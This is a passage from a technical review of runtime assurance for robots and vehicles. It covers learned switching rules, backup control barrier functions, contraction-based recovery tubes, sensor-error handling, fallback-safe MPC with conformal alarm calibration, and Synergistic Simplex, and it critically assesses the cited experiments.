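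They let a program learn the switching rule by trial and error. It earns a reward of 1 for each tick in which the primary controller is in charge and a penalty for reaching an unsafe state. A reward *k* ticks in the future counts for only *γ*ᵏ of its value, where *γ* is slightly below 1, so all future rewards together are worth at most 1/(1 − *γ*). For a system with *n* states, they set the penalty at

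1/(*γ*ⁿ(1 − *γ*)).

A fixed rule that ever reaches an unsafe state must do so in fewer than *n* ticks, since otherwise the system would repeat a state first and then loop. Even after discounting, the penalty then outweighs all possible rewards. Any fixed rule with a total of zero or more is therefore safe, and the best such rule uses the primary controller as much as safety allows.

In practice, *n* is very large, so they replaced it with the length of a training run. With *γ* = 0.995 and a training run of 400 ticks, the penalty is about 1,485. They compared the learned rule with a monitor that computes reachable sets for the primary controller. The table shows the share of time the primary controller was in charge, averaged over 100 simulated runs per scenario.

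| Scenario | Learned rule | Reachable sets |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Vehicle following a turning leader | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft following a leader among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four aircraft following a leader | 46.8% | 53.8% |

The learned rule was also faster, taking 3 to 6 milliseconds per decision, while computing the reachable sets took up to 876 milliseconds with four followers. But in all scenarios except the first, the competing monitor checked only whether the primary controller would enter an unsafe state, not whether the fallback could recover. The results therefore do not show how learning compares with the simulation and reachability tests described above.

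Neither method had an accident in these runs. However, a system with a true failure rate of one in a hundred would still have a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. The theorem does not guarantee that the trained neural network is safe, because it applies to the best possible rule, which the network only approximates. Miller and colleagues also train the network with a particular primary controller, so engineers would have to test the switching rule again whenever they updated that controller. Runtime assurance is meant to avoid this retesting.

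### Choosing among several fallbacks

For the delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path, Jäger and colleagues combine regions computed in advance with information about the current situation. Before deployment, a program divides the possible curvatures of the path into narrow ranges and the robot's possible positions and headings into cells. For each range and cell, it computes every trajectory the robot could follow during 3.5 seconds under the fallback. It keeps the cell if every trajectory stays within a metre of the path and enters a small ellipse around the target. Otherwise, it splits the cell and checks the smaller cells. This computation took about 100 minutes for one fallback.

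During operation, the monitor estimates the curvature of the path ahead and looks up the predicted state in the regions for that curvature. Over 81,749 decisions, this took an average of 0.028 milliseconds and a maximum of 4.13 milliseconds, within a sampling period of 50 milliseconds.

The robot has two fallbacks, one that drives at up to 1 m/s and one that drives at up to 1.5 m/s. The slower one can recover from more states, but the faster one usually recovers sooner. After the slower fallback takes over, the monitor switches to the faster one as soon as that one can finish the recovery.

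In simulations that used the same model as the proofs, a fault reversed the primary controller's steering for three seconds. Predicting one tick ahead kept the robot within the metre in all 4,000 runs, but it was not enough on the real robot. Jäger and colleagues repeated the tests on circular tracks and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted. The table combines their results for each fallback alone and for both together.

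| Prediction | Handovers | Handovers with a violation | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tick (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 5 ticks (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 10 ticks (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 15 ticks (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The model left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits, so the real robot needed more room than the proofs allowed. All three violations at ten ticks occurred when both fallbacks were available. Jäger and colleagues attribute them to switching directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. In a more realistic simulation that included wheel slip, ten ticks had appeared to be enough.

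They then drove the robot through an urban test course with a neural network as the primary controller and a prediction of 12 ticks, a value they had not tried on the circular tracks. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path, and a fallback took over about once per run.

The longer prediction adds a safety margin, but it weakens the original argument. With a one-tick prediction, the monitor checks the state in which the fallback may have to take over. With 15 ticks, it checks a state that the robot will reach only if the primary controller repeats the same command for three quarters of a second. A robot close to the edge of the recoverable set could pass this test because its current command would steer it back, and then leave the set when the next command is different. Checking every state along the prediction would remove this weakness. Jäger and colleagues propose including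 slip, delays and acceleration limits in the proofs themselves, so that engineers need not find the margin by experiment.

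## Recovery tubes for controllers run at their limits

Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot needed more room than its proofs allowed because their model left out wheel slip. Such errors grow as a machine approaches its physical limits. A tyre's behaviour is much harder to predict when it is about to slide than when it grips, and engineers have little data on sliding because they normally avoid it. Yet some machines, such as racing cars and the racing drones that learned controllers have flown to beat human champions, perform best near their limits.

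Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, argue that most formal safety methods are weakest when controllers run at their limits. These methods keep the machine inside a forward-invariant set, so they need a model that is accurate up to the edge of that set. Berrueta and colleagues certify only that a fallback can return the machine to a reference trajectory, so the primary controller can be aggressive, learned or experimental. They acknowledge that runtime assurance already rests on this idea and cite Nigam and Talcott's work as a predecessor. They add a guaranteed speed of recovery and a measure of how close the machine is to losing its certified recovery.

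### Control barrier functions

One of the methods they criticise is the control barrier function, the theory behind the barrier constraint in the car example. A barrier function *h* assigns each state a number that is at least zero inside the set the machine must not leave, and negative outside it. In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo proved that a system stays in such a set exactly when *h* is not falling anywhere on the set's edge. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey the modern version, which extends the condition to the interior:

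d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*).

Here *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. If every state has a command that satisfies this condition, *h* is a control barrier function, and the kind of filter described earlier can enforce the condition. For the car, *h* is the margin *m* = *d* − *v*²/16, and *α* multiplies it by *k*.

The designer can choose *α* so that the condition lets the machine operate close to the edge. If *k* is 20 per second, the filter in a car travelling at 10 m/s starts to act 6.75 m from the crossing, compared with 16.25 m in the earlier example.

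It also provides a form of recovery if noise pushes the state out of the set, because *h* is then negative and the condition requires it to rise. With *α*(*h*) = *k*·*h*, the violation shrinks at least as fast as e^(−*kt*). Under a lasting disturbance, the system may settle outside the original set, but *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which it stays within a somewhat larger one.

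This assumes that the actuators can deliver the required command. If the car's margin is −1 m, the constraint requires braking harder than 8 m/s², which is impossible. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that a filter's optimisation problem may have no solution when safety constraints conflict with actuator limits, and derive tests for ruling this out in linear systems.

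### Backup control barrier functions

To find a valid barrier function, an engineer has to find a set in which the machine can stay indefinitely. The standard method for nonlinear systems solves the Hamilton–Jacobi partial differential equation on a grid. According to *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021), this method cannot handle more than four or five state variables.

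Their alternative builds the set by simulating a fallback in every cycle, as some of the monitors in the previous section do. The filter sets *h* to the smaller of two values, the smallest safety margin along the simulated path and the margin by which the path's end lies inside a small target set. The state is in the fallback's recoverable set exactly when *h* is at least zero. For a car whose fallback is full braking, *h* is again *d* − *v*²/16.

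The filter imposes the barrier condition at every point of the simulated path. As long as *h* is at least zero, some command always satisfies this condition, because the fallback's own command keeps the machine on that path.

The size of the resulting set depends on the fallback. In a lane-keeping example, Chen and colleagues first obtained a set clearly smaller than the Hamilton–Jacobi one. When they used a more aggressive fallback that also slowed the car to a stop, the two sets were almost identical. The method also works for larger systems. For a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) with 16 state variables, each cycle took about 5 milliseconds of simulation and 28 milliseconds of optimisation. Chen and colleagues say the method does not handle malicious disturbances well.

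Berrueta and colleagues agree that backup filters, like their own method, place the modelling burden on the fallback. They object that such a filter blends the commands of two controllers, so the machine follows neither one's intended path, and that it must run a simulation at every step. They also object that its recoverability test gives only a yes or no and doesn't show how fast the system would recover.

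### Contraction

Berrueta and colleagues obtain this speed from contraction theory. A system is contracting if all its trajectories converge exponentially to one another, wherever they start. Lohmiller and Slotine write in *Contraction Analysis of Nonlinear Distributed Systems* that such a system's initial conditions and temporary disturbances are "forgotten exponentially fast".

Trajectories of a contracting system converge towards one another, but they need not settle at any point. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) gives the example of a quantity *x* that changes at the rate −*x* + e^*t*. Trajectories that start at 0 and 1 both pass 10 by time 3 and keep growing, but the gap between them has by then shrunk from 1 to 0.05. Contraction therefore suits recovery to a moving reference, such as the line a racing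 car follows round a track.

The mass from the previous section, whose fallback acts like a spring with a damper, shows how this works. Suppose the fallback now follows a moving reference instead of holding the mass at zero. Let *p* and *v* be the deviations from the reference in position and velocity. They obey the same equations as before: *p* changes at the rate *v*, and *v* at the rate −*p* − *v*. Measure the distance *D* from the reference by

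*D*² = *p*² + *pv* + *v*².

Substituting the rates shows that *D*² changes at the rate −*D*². The distance *D* therefore shrinks at the rate 0.5·*D* and halves every 1.4 units of time.

The rule for measuring distance is called a metric. In general it is a matrix *M* that may vary with state and time, and the distance between two states is the length of the shortest path between them as measured by *M*. If *A* is the matrix of derivatives of the fallback's motion with respect to the state, neighbouring trajectories approach each other at rate *γ* when

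d*M*/d*t* + *A*ᵀ*M* + *MA* ⪯ −2*γM*.

The symbol ⪯ means that the right side minus the left side has no negative eigenvalues. For a linear system and a constant *M*, the inequality is essentially the Lyapunov condition from the previous section.

### The recovery tube

A recovery tube contains all states within a distance *r* of the reference. Berrueta and colleagues require four things of it, which engineers check before deployment:

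- The reference is itself a trajectory that the fallback would follow.
- The fallback satisfies the contraction condition throughout the tube and slightly beyond it.
- Every state in the tube is safe.
- The actuators can deliver every command that the fallback issues there.

If the monitor hands over at time *τ* while the machine is in the tube, then at every later time *t*

*D*(*t*) ≤ e^(−*γ*(*t* − *τ*))·*D*(*τ*).

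At the edge of the tube, the machine's distance from the reference falls at a rate of at least *γr*, so the machine cannot leave. Because it stays inside, the contraction condition always applies, which gives the exponential bound. The machine is therefore safe after the handover, and the monitor can predict how close to the reference it will be at any later time.

A disturbance pushes against this convergence. Suppose that disturbances and model errors together can increase *D* at a rate of at most *w*. The machine still stays in the tube if

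*w* ≤ *γr*,

and its distance from the reference then obeys

*D*(*t*) ≤ e^(−*γ*(*t* − *τ*))·*D*(*τ*) + (*w*/*γ*)·(1 − e^(−*γ*(*t* − *τ*))).

The first term decays to zero, so the machine eventually comes within about *w*/*γ* of the reference but may get no closer. If the fallback cannot follow the reference exactly, *w* also includes the mismatch.

For the same fallback, the choice of metric strongly affects how much disturbance an engineer can certify. If the mass must stay within 1 of the reference in both position and velocity, the largest tube under the metric above has a radius of 0.87. With *γ* = 0.5, it tolerates any push that changes the acceleration by up to 0.43. The ellipse from the previous section covers almost the same area, but the same calculation certifies a rate of only 0.083 and a push of 0.079.

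### Choosing the time of handover

The monitor repeatedly predicts where the primary controller will take the machine over the next few seconds. Let *τ*exit be the first time the predicted path leaves the tube. If the prediction is right, a handover at any time before *τ*exit is safe, because the machine is still in the tube at the handover and the convergence result applies from then on. The interval of safe handover times ends at *τ*exit even if the predicted path later re-enters the tube.

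The monitor picks the handover time within the interval that minimises the sum of three terms. Let *E* = *D*²/2, which Berrueta and colleagues call the recovery energy. The first term is *E* at the handover. The second compares *E* after a short period under the fallback with *E* after the same period under the primary controller. The third penalises an abrupt change of command. A poor solution may make the handover rough or early, but not unsafe, as long as the chosen time lies in the interval.

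The measure used to choose the handover time includes no reward for keeping the primary controller in charge, so the monitor may hand over long before it has to. In one of the paper's worked examples, the predicted path left the tube after 1.71 units of time, but the best handover time by this measure was 0.70.

The prediction may also be wrong. Berrueta and colleagues answer that the monitor checks the measured state again at every update, and they derive a margin that covers the time in between. If *E* is changing at the rate *E*′ under the primary controller, and *C* is the most that this rate can itself change per unit of time, the machine is sure to stay in the tube for a further time *s* as long as

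*E* + *E*′·*s* + ½·*C*·*s*² ≤ *r*²/2.

For a tube of radius 1, the limit is 0.5. If *E* is 0.3 and rising by 0.1 per second, and *C* is 0.4, the primary controller can safely keep control for another 0.78 seconds.

This margin depends on the primary controller, although Berrueta and colleagues write that their method places no modelling requirement on it. The bound *C* must hold for everything the controller might do before the next check, and a retrained network could exceed it. SOTER avoids this problem by allowing for any command. A designer could do the same here by calculating *E*′ and *C* for the worst available commands, but the monitor would then hand over earlier.

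### How much of the viability kernel a tube can cover

A larger tube leaves the primary controller more room. To enlarge a tube, Berrueta and colleagues start with an ellipse and bend it in small steps. Each step shifts one coordinate by an amount that depends on the others, which changes the tube's shape but not its volume. An optimisation then inflates the bent tube, and a separate check of its whole boundary accepts or rejects the result. The monitor can still test a state with a single formula, because distances are measured along straight lines in the bent coordinates.

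The paper tests this on an artificial system with two state variables, chosen because its viability kernel is known exactly. The state drifts away from the origin at a speed equal to eight times its distance from the origin. The actuators are strong enough to hold it still anywhere inside a rounded box, but no command can overcome the drift outside it. In the table below, the tube's share and the two finite horizons come from the paper. The other shares follow from the paper's areas and formulas.

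| Set | Share of the viability kernel |
|---|---|
| Original tube | 40% |
| Largest ellipse without further bending | 79% |
| Tube after eight bending steps | 82.9% |
| Backup filter's set, horizon 1.25 | 63% |
| Backup filter's set, horizon 2.29 | 82.9% |
| Backup filter's set, horizon of about 3.3 or more | 94% |

Most of the growth came from choosing a better ellipse, and the bending added less than four percentage points. The comparison with the backup filter depends on how far ahead the filter simulates. Berrueta and colleagues show the sets at a horizon of 1.25, where the tube is 31.7% larger than the filter's set, and they report the horizon at which the two are equal. Beyond that horizon, the filter's set is larger, because only the actuator limit then restricts its fallback. They reply that the tube needs no horizon or simulation and comes with a rate of convergence.

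The exact construction also requires actuators that can push the state in any direction. A car cannot accelerate sideways on command, and a quadrotor has to tilt first. Berrueta and colleagues used plain ellipses in both vehicle tests, so the 82.9% figure gives little indication of how much of those vehicles' viability kernels the tubes covered.

### Twenty simulated flights past an obstacle

In the second test, a simulated quadrotor had to fly 12 m past an obstacle as quickly as possible. The obstacle's half-width varied between 0.66 and 0.80 m, and no controller was given its exact shape. The primary controller followed a fast plan that treated the obstacle as a ball with a radius of only 0.30 m. The fallback followed a path around a ball with a radius of 0.80 m, which was certain to contain the obstacle. Gusts accelerated the drone by up to 0.12 m/s².

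| Method | Flights that reached the goal | Mean time | Mean path length | Mean clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier function | 0 of 20 | – | – | – |
| Backup barrier function | 20 of 20 | 6.72 s | 13.40 m | 22.7 cm |
| Recovery tube | 20 of 20 | 5.21 s | 12.34 m | 14.6 cm |

The standard barrier function collided every time because its constraint described the ball of 0.30 m, less than half the width of the real obstacle. As Berrueta and colleagues explain, the set that the filter kept invariant was not the true safe set. They applied the filter to the primary controller alone, using that controller's assumption about the obstacle, while the other two methods had a fallback designed for the full 0.80 m. A recovery tube around a path that cleared only 0.30 m would also have led to collisions. The result shows that a filter fails when it is given the wrong obstacle size, but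 not how a standard barrier function would have performed with the right one.

The comparison with the backup filter is fairer, since both methods used the same two controllers and the same estimate of the obstacle. The tube method was 22.5% faster and passed closer to the obstacle. Berrueta and colleagues attribute the difference to the tube method's switching between controllers, whereas the backup filter kept blending their commands and made a wide detour.

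The fast plan probably contributed little to this result. The tube allowed a deviation of at most 8 cm from the fallback's trajectory, and no flight left the tube, so the fallback alone would probably have arrived at about the same time. Flights with the fallback alone would have shown whether this is true, but Berrueta and colleagues report none.

All 20 tubes were verified by dividing them into 351,654 cells and checking each cell with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of numbers instead of single values. The certified rate was 0.14 per second, which guaranteed only that the distance to the reference would halve in about five seconds, nearly the length of the whole flight. The slow rate also lowered *γr*, the largest disturbance the guarantee covered. The gusts exceeded this limit, but the drone stayed in the tube. In seven flights, it reached the edge of the tube before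 the planned handover. Each time, the monitor switched to the fallback there, and the fallback recovered the drone.

Berrueta and colleagues compared their method with the 2021 version of the backup filter, and later versions address some of that version's weaknesses. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) adds running estimates of unknown model parameters to the constraint, and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) allows for errors in the estimated state.

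### A racing car in the rain

The third test used a full-size autonomous racing car on a wet track, at speeds of up to 20 m/s. The primary controller followed an aggressive racing line that engineers had tuned for more grip than the wet track offered. The fallback followed a conservative line. The monitor measured only the car's sideways distance *e* from the conservative line, in metres, and the rate *e*′ at which this distance changed, in metres per second. The tube consisted of the states with

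0.5·*e*² + 1.5·*e*′² ≤ 1.

It allowed a car to be up to 1.41 m from the line when running parallel to it, and to drift sideways at up to 0.82 m/s when crossing it.

In a 30-minute run, the system made eight recoveries. In the one that Berrueta and colleagues describe in detail, the monitor predicted a violation 1.68 seconds ahead and scheduled the handover for 0.75 seconds ahead. The sideways error peaked at less than 0.5 m, then fell. To summarize each recovery, they add the sizes of *e* and *e*′. The median of this sum fell from 0.38 just before the handovers to 0.04 after the recoveries.

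These numbers show that the handovers worked on a real vehicle with all computations on board. But the recoveries did not test the edge of the tube, so a tube drawn somewhat too wide would also have passed. Both *e* and *e*′ were below 0.5, which puts the left side of the formula below 0.5, half the permitted value. In half of the recoveries, the sum was 0.38 or less, so the left side was at most 0.22.

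The car also ran a simplified version of the method because the full calculation was too slow. The monitor used a first-order estimate of the effect of a half-second handover, checked the predicted path at 200 points, and ignored a predicted violation unless it recurred in successive updates. Berrueta and colleagues reply that the theory already accounts for these simplifications, since errors in the model and the reference use up part of the tolerance *γr*, and the other approximations affect only which handover time the monitor picks.

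That reply holds only if the theorem's conditions are met. The car must still be in the tube at the handover, even if the monitor waits for a second prediction to confirm the first. The combined disturbance must also stay below *γr*, but the paper gives neither a value of *γ* for the car nor a measured bound on the disturbance from the wet track. The certificate is therefore much weaker evidence here than in the simulated flights, where a computer checked each tube.

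There was also no comparison run, so nobody can tell whether the car would have left the track in any of the eight corners under the primary controller alone, or how much time the method saved over the fallback alone or a backup filter.

### Recoverability against invariance

The primary controller, monitor and fallback together make the tube forward invariant, even though the paper's title contrasts recoverability with invariance. The monitor must stop the primary controller before the machine leaves the tube, and the fallback then keeps the machine inside. The proof for disturbed systems relies on Nagumo's theorem, which also underlies barrier functions.

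Berrueta and colleagues say they move the invariance requirement from the primary controller to the fallback. They object to methods that, as they describe them, certify the primary controller's own closed loop. Runtime assurance generally doesn't certify that loop. Hobbs and colleagues define safety as invariance of the closed loop including the assurance mechanism, and require it to hold whatever the primary controller does. By that definition, a recovery tube is another way to keep a set invariant.

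The argument about accurate models is stronger, but it also has limits. The fallback's model has to be accurate everywhere in the tube, including at the edge, where an aggressive primary controller may have left the car with its tyres close to sliding. But engineers can use a fallback controller they understand well and make the tube small enough to exclude the states they cannot model. A smaller tube also gives the primary controller less room, as with the 8 cm in the flight test.

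Berrueta and colleagues are right that a filter can reduce performance before the machine reaches the edge of the set, but whether it does depends on the filter. According to *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025), existing filters based on invariant sets typically act only at the boundary. The paper's filter has a single parameter for how early it intervenes, and it guarantees that a machine outside the set returns to it under bounded disturbances. This return is asymptotic, so the machine gets ever closer to the set, but with no stated deadline. A recovery tube with a known *γ* provides a deadline, which makes it the most useful of the methods compared here for a designer who has to meet a time limit like Nigam and Talcott's.

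### Returning control to the primary controller

The theorems cover a single handover, after which the fallback keeps control permanently. But the racing car made eight recoveries in one run, so control must have returned to the primary controller between them. The paper does not describe how, and its guarantee does not cover that step. Berrueta and colleagues list a certified condition for returning control as future work.

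Their existing results provide part of one. The theorem requires only that the machine start in the tube, and it is still there after a recovery, so the same argument applies to the next period under the primary controller. To prevent chatter, the monitor could wait to return control until the distance to the reference has fallen to half the radius, a threshold similar to the inner set in SOTER. At the rate certified for the quadrotor, this would take up to five seconds from the edge of the tube without disturbances. With disturbances, the threshold must be larger than *w*/*γ*, because the machine may never get closer to the reference than that and the fallback would then keep control indefinitely.

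## Recoverability when the state is measured wrongly

A monitor has only an estimate of the state from sensors. If the estimate is wrong, the monitor can hand over to the fallback too late, even when engineers have computed the recoverable set correctly. Suppose the scalar system with growth factor 1.48 is at 0.65 and the sensor reads 0.60. The recoverable set ends at 0.625, so the monitor treats the state as recoverable. Even at full effort, the fallback then takes the system to 0.662, 0.680 and 0.706, and eventually out of the safe set.

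### Measurement error and the trigger set

If the measurement error has a known bound, the monitor can allow for it by lowering the limit of the trigger set by that amount. With one step of delay, the trigger set of the scalar system ends at 0.355. If the sensor can be off by up to 0.05, a reading of 0.355 may mean a true deviation of 0.405, so the monitor can leave the primary controller in charge only up to a reading of 0.305. With two steps of delay, the limit falls from 0.172 to 0.122. With three steps, the limit is 0.049 even with a perfect sensor, which is less than the possible error, so no trigger set remains.

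The fallback also relies on the sensor. Close to zero, it cancels the deviation by pushing with 1.48 times the value it reads, so a sensor error of 0.05 can leave the system up to 0.074 from zero. The fallback cannot reliably bring the system any closer, so a designer who chose a smaller recovery target could not prove recovery. Far from zero, the error is harmless because the fallback applies full effort anyway.

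The same measurement error can move the limit by different amounts, depending on the state. In the car, a distance error of 20 cm always moves the limit by 20 cm. But if the speed is 0.5 m/s higher than the reading, the car needs an extra 0.52 m to stop when the reading is 8 m/s and an extra 0.14 m when it is 2 m/s. In general, the fallback must be able to recover from every state consistent with the reading.

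The error can also grow after the handover. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) points out that every new measurement or disturbance changes it. A margin that is wide enough at the handover may therefore be too narrow later in the recovery, so the paper's method tracks the error throughout.

*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* takes a similar approach for filters that simulate a fallback. The filter starts the simulation from the estimated state and surrounds the predicted path with an envelope wide enough to contain the true path. The two paths differ because the starting point is uncertain and because the real fallback will also act on estimates. If the whole envelope is safe, the machine is safe, and there is always a command within the actuator limits that keeps it safe. The proof assumes bounded measurement noise and no disturbance to the machine itself.

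*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) strengthens the barrier condition without changing the safe set, so the original set stays forward invariant despite small errors in the state estimate. Stricter settings give stronger guarantees, but very strict ones make the command swing widely when the estimate changes slightly.

### Sensor error in the proved condition

Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex monitors compare successive measurements with a model. Before deployment, engineers prove that the controller preserves the invariant *J* for every possible true value within a distance Δ of the reading, since any of them may be the actual one. During operation, the monitor checks only whether the model allows a transition between some pair of possible true values close enough to two successive readings. If it required this for every such pair, ordinary sensor noise would constantly set off alarms.

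The monitor handles uncertainty in the actuators the same way. If a car's brakes can slow it at anywhere from 7 to 8 m/s², and it starts braking fully at 10 m/s, the monitor accepts any speed from 9.2 to 9.3 m/s a tenth of a second later.

A monitor that compares only consecutive readings can miss a slow drift. In Mitsch and Platzer's example, an aircraft measures the constant speed of another aircraft with an error of up to 0.1, so two readings can differ by at most 0.2. Suppose the readings are 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70. The monitor raises no alarm, because each reading is within 0.2 of the one before. But no constant speed fits all three, because the speed must be at most 0.55 to produce the first reading and at least 0.60 to produce the last.

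Their improved monitor stores the range of true values consistent with all readings so far. This range is 0.35 to 0.55 after the reading of 0.45 and 0.50 to 0.55 after the reading of 0.60. The reading of 0.70 rules out every remaining value, so the monitor raises the alarm. As long as the readings agree, the range tends to narrow, and the controller can use a smaller safety margin than Δ.

In simulations with perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With noisy sensors, 6% of the steps that a water tank's monitor accepted contained a real deviation from the model. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees safety while the checks succeed but does not guarantee that they find every deviation.

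The theorem assumes that no reading is off by more than Δ. A neural network that estimates position from camera images can violate this assumption, because in unfamiliar weather its estimate can be wrong by any amount.

### Recovery without a sensor

When the vision system fails, the fallback has to manage without it. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, assume that the machine still has a simpler measurement *y* = *g*(*x*), such as its speed, which does not reveal the full state. They define a recovery set *X*R as a set of safe states in which the machine can remain using *y* alone. More exactly, there must be a recovery policy *π* such that

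*f*(*x*, *π*(*g*(*x*)), *w*) is in *X*R for every *x* in *X*R and every possible disturbance *w*,

where *f* gives the state one tick later. The recovery set is thus forward invariant under a controller that does not know where the machine is. For example, a drone that has landed in a field needs no obstacle detector to stay there.

Reaching the field without vision is harder, since a drone that simply descends may land on a road. Sinha and colleagues therefore restrict normal flight so that the drone always has a way to reach a recovery set blind. They use model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps ahead at every tick, carries out the first step and plans again. Each tick goes as follows:

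1. The controller looks for two plans that begin with the same command. The normal plan may use the vision system, but the fallback plan may use only *y*.
2. It requires every state that the machine could reach under the fallback plan to be safe, and every possible final state to lie in the recovery set. This calculation allows for disturbances and for vision errors up to a chosen bound.
3. If the monitor reports no vision failure, the controller sends the shared command to the plant.
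4. If the monitor does report one, the controller ignores the new estimate, continues the fallback plan from the previous tick and then switches to the recovery policy.

The machine can still follow the old fallback plan because it has just carried out that plan's first command. Sinha and colleagues prove that the machine never violates a constraint if suitable plans exist at the start and the vision error stays within the bound until the alarm. The designer chooses the bound. A larger bound makes the monitor start the fallback less often, but it also makes normal operation more cautious.

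Tests of this approach used a simulated drone whose monitor detected every vision failure perfectly. In one test, the drone was landing by camera when its vision failed after 1.5 seconds. It broke off the landing and climbed away, whereas a drone whose controller assumed working vision crashed. In another test, the drone had to cross a road. It kept a landing site on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed once it had found a safe plan for landing on the far side. A drone whose controller looked for a fallback plan only after the failure came down on the road.

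### Calibrating the alarm

A real monitor has to detect on its own that the vision system has failed. Sinha and colleagues give it an anomaly score, a number that should rise as the camera images become less like the training images. The score may be unreliable, so they calibrate the alarm with trial runs in which they know the true state. From each run with a vision failure, they record the score at the moment the error first exceeded the bound. In operation, the alarm sounds unless the current score is lower than nearly all the recorded scores.

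This is a form of conformal prediction, a statistical method that requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. If *N* trial runs contained a failure and conditions have not changed, the probability of missing a failure is at most

*δ* + 1/(*N* + 1),

where the designer chooses *δ*. The method uses one score per run because successive images within a run are too similar to count as independent evidence.

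In the main test, a simulated aircraft taxied along a runway and had to stay within 6 m of the centreline. Its network was trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings, but the test also included rain, snow and darkness. Errors of up to 1.3 m in position and 7 degrees in heading counted as acceptable, and the fallback braked the aircraft to a stop. After 100 trial runs, Sinha and colleagues tested the system on 900 others. The rate of missed failures stayed below the theoretical bound at every setting. With the bound at 5%, the alarm almost never sounded in a run without a failure. With the bound at 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that the fallback stopped would have left it otherwise.

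A 10% chance of missing a failure is far too high for real aircraft, and lower limits need much more data. A limit of 5% requires at least 20 vision failures in the trial runs, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 1,000. The guarantee also weakens if the weather in service differs from the weather in the trials, and calculating closely how much it weakens requires further assumptions. Once the fallback has started, the method never returns control to normal operation.

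### Learned perception in the trusted layer

A trusted perception system is often much cruder than a learned one, which leads to needless braking. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on Perception Simplex, an earlier design that backs up a car's learned obstacle detector with a conventional one. The conventional detector uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and provably finds any obstacle at distance *x* that is at least *kx* + *b* tall, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Engineers can use this guarantee to calculate a speed below which the car can always stop in time. But the conventional detector has no lane information, so the car also brakes for obstacles beside its path.

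Synergistic Simplex lets the trusted layer use the lane boundaries that the learned system detects. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything further away. When the trusted layer rejects a command, it sends the learned planner the obstacle's location and requests a new plan. It brakes only if the new plan fails the same safety check.

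Asking for a new plan adds no risk as long as the check is sound and leaves time to brake. Using learned lane boundaries is harder to justify, because safety standards prohibit unverified information in a trusted layer. Bansal and colleagues allow it only if the function that supplies the information neither feeds the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. For instance, they exclude an image-processing step that feeds the learned detector, because a fault there could cause errors in both detectors at once.

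They prove that the car is as safe as under Perception Simplex if the learned obstacle detector is the only component that fails. The designs differ if lane detection fails too. Let *f*1 be the probability that a lane fault leads to a system failure directly, *f*2 the same for an obstacle fault that nothing corrects, and *f*3 the probability that a lane fault misleads the trusted layer. When both faults are present, the probability of a system failure is *f*1 under Perception Simplex and

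*f*1 + *f*2*f*3 − *f*1*f*2*f*3

under Synergistic Simplex. If all three values are 0.5, for example, it rises from 50% to 62.5%, compared with 75% for a car without a trusted layer. Bansal and colleagues reply that neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails. That is true, but the older design would still have braked for the missed obstacle, whereas the new one may place it in another lane and drive on.

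Their definition of independence also allows common causes of failure, because two functions count as independent if neither uses the other's output, even if both process the same images. In the experiments, a single neural network detected both lanes and obstacles, so low sun or an unfamiliar road surface could plausibly have disabled both functions at once.

Bansal and colleagues ran each design ten times in two simulated situations. They made the learned system fail to react to a stationary obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road.

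| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane | Time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

When the obstacle was in their own lane, both protected cars stopped in front of it, which ended the run. The network in these tests could not accept requests for a new plan, so Bansal and colleagues tested those requests in another simulator, where the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. All the tests assumed working sensors and correct lane boundaries, so they show how much correct lane information helps, but not what happens when the information is wrong.

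### Monitors with error rates

If engineers cannot rule out errors, they can try to calculate the risk that remains. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) takes each state the system might be in, multiplies its risk by its probability given the sensor readings so far, and adds up the results. If there is a 90% chance that the system is in a state with a 1% risk and a 10% chance that it is in one with a 50% risk, the total risk is 5.9%. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) notes that even an ideal monitor can estimate the risk wrongly, because it has only the sensor readings.

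A monitor that raises an alarm above some level of risk can miss an alarm or raise a false one. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) defines a missed alarm as an unsafe sequence of readings that the monitor lets pass, and a false alarm as a safe sequence that it flags. Under runtime assurance, a missed alarm leads to a late handover and a false alarm to an unnecessary one.

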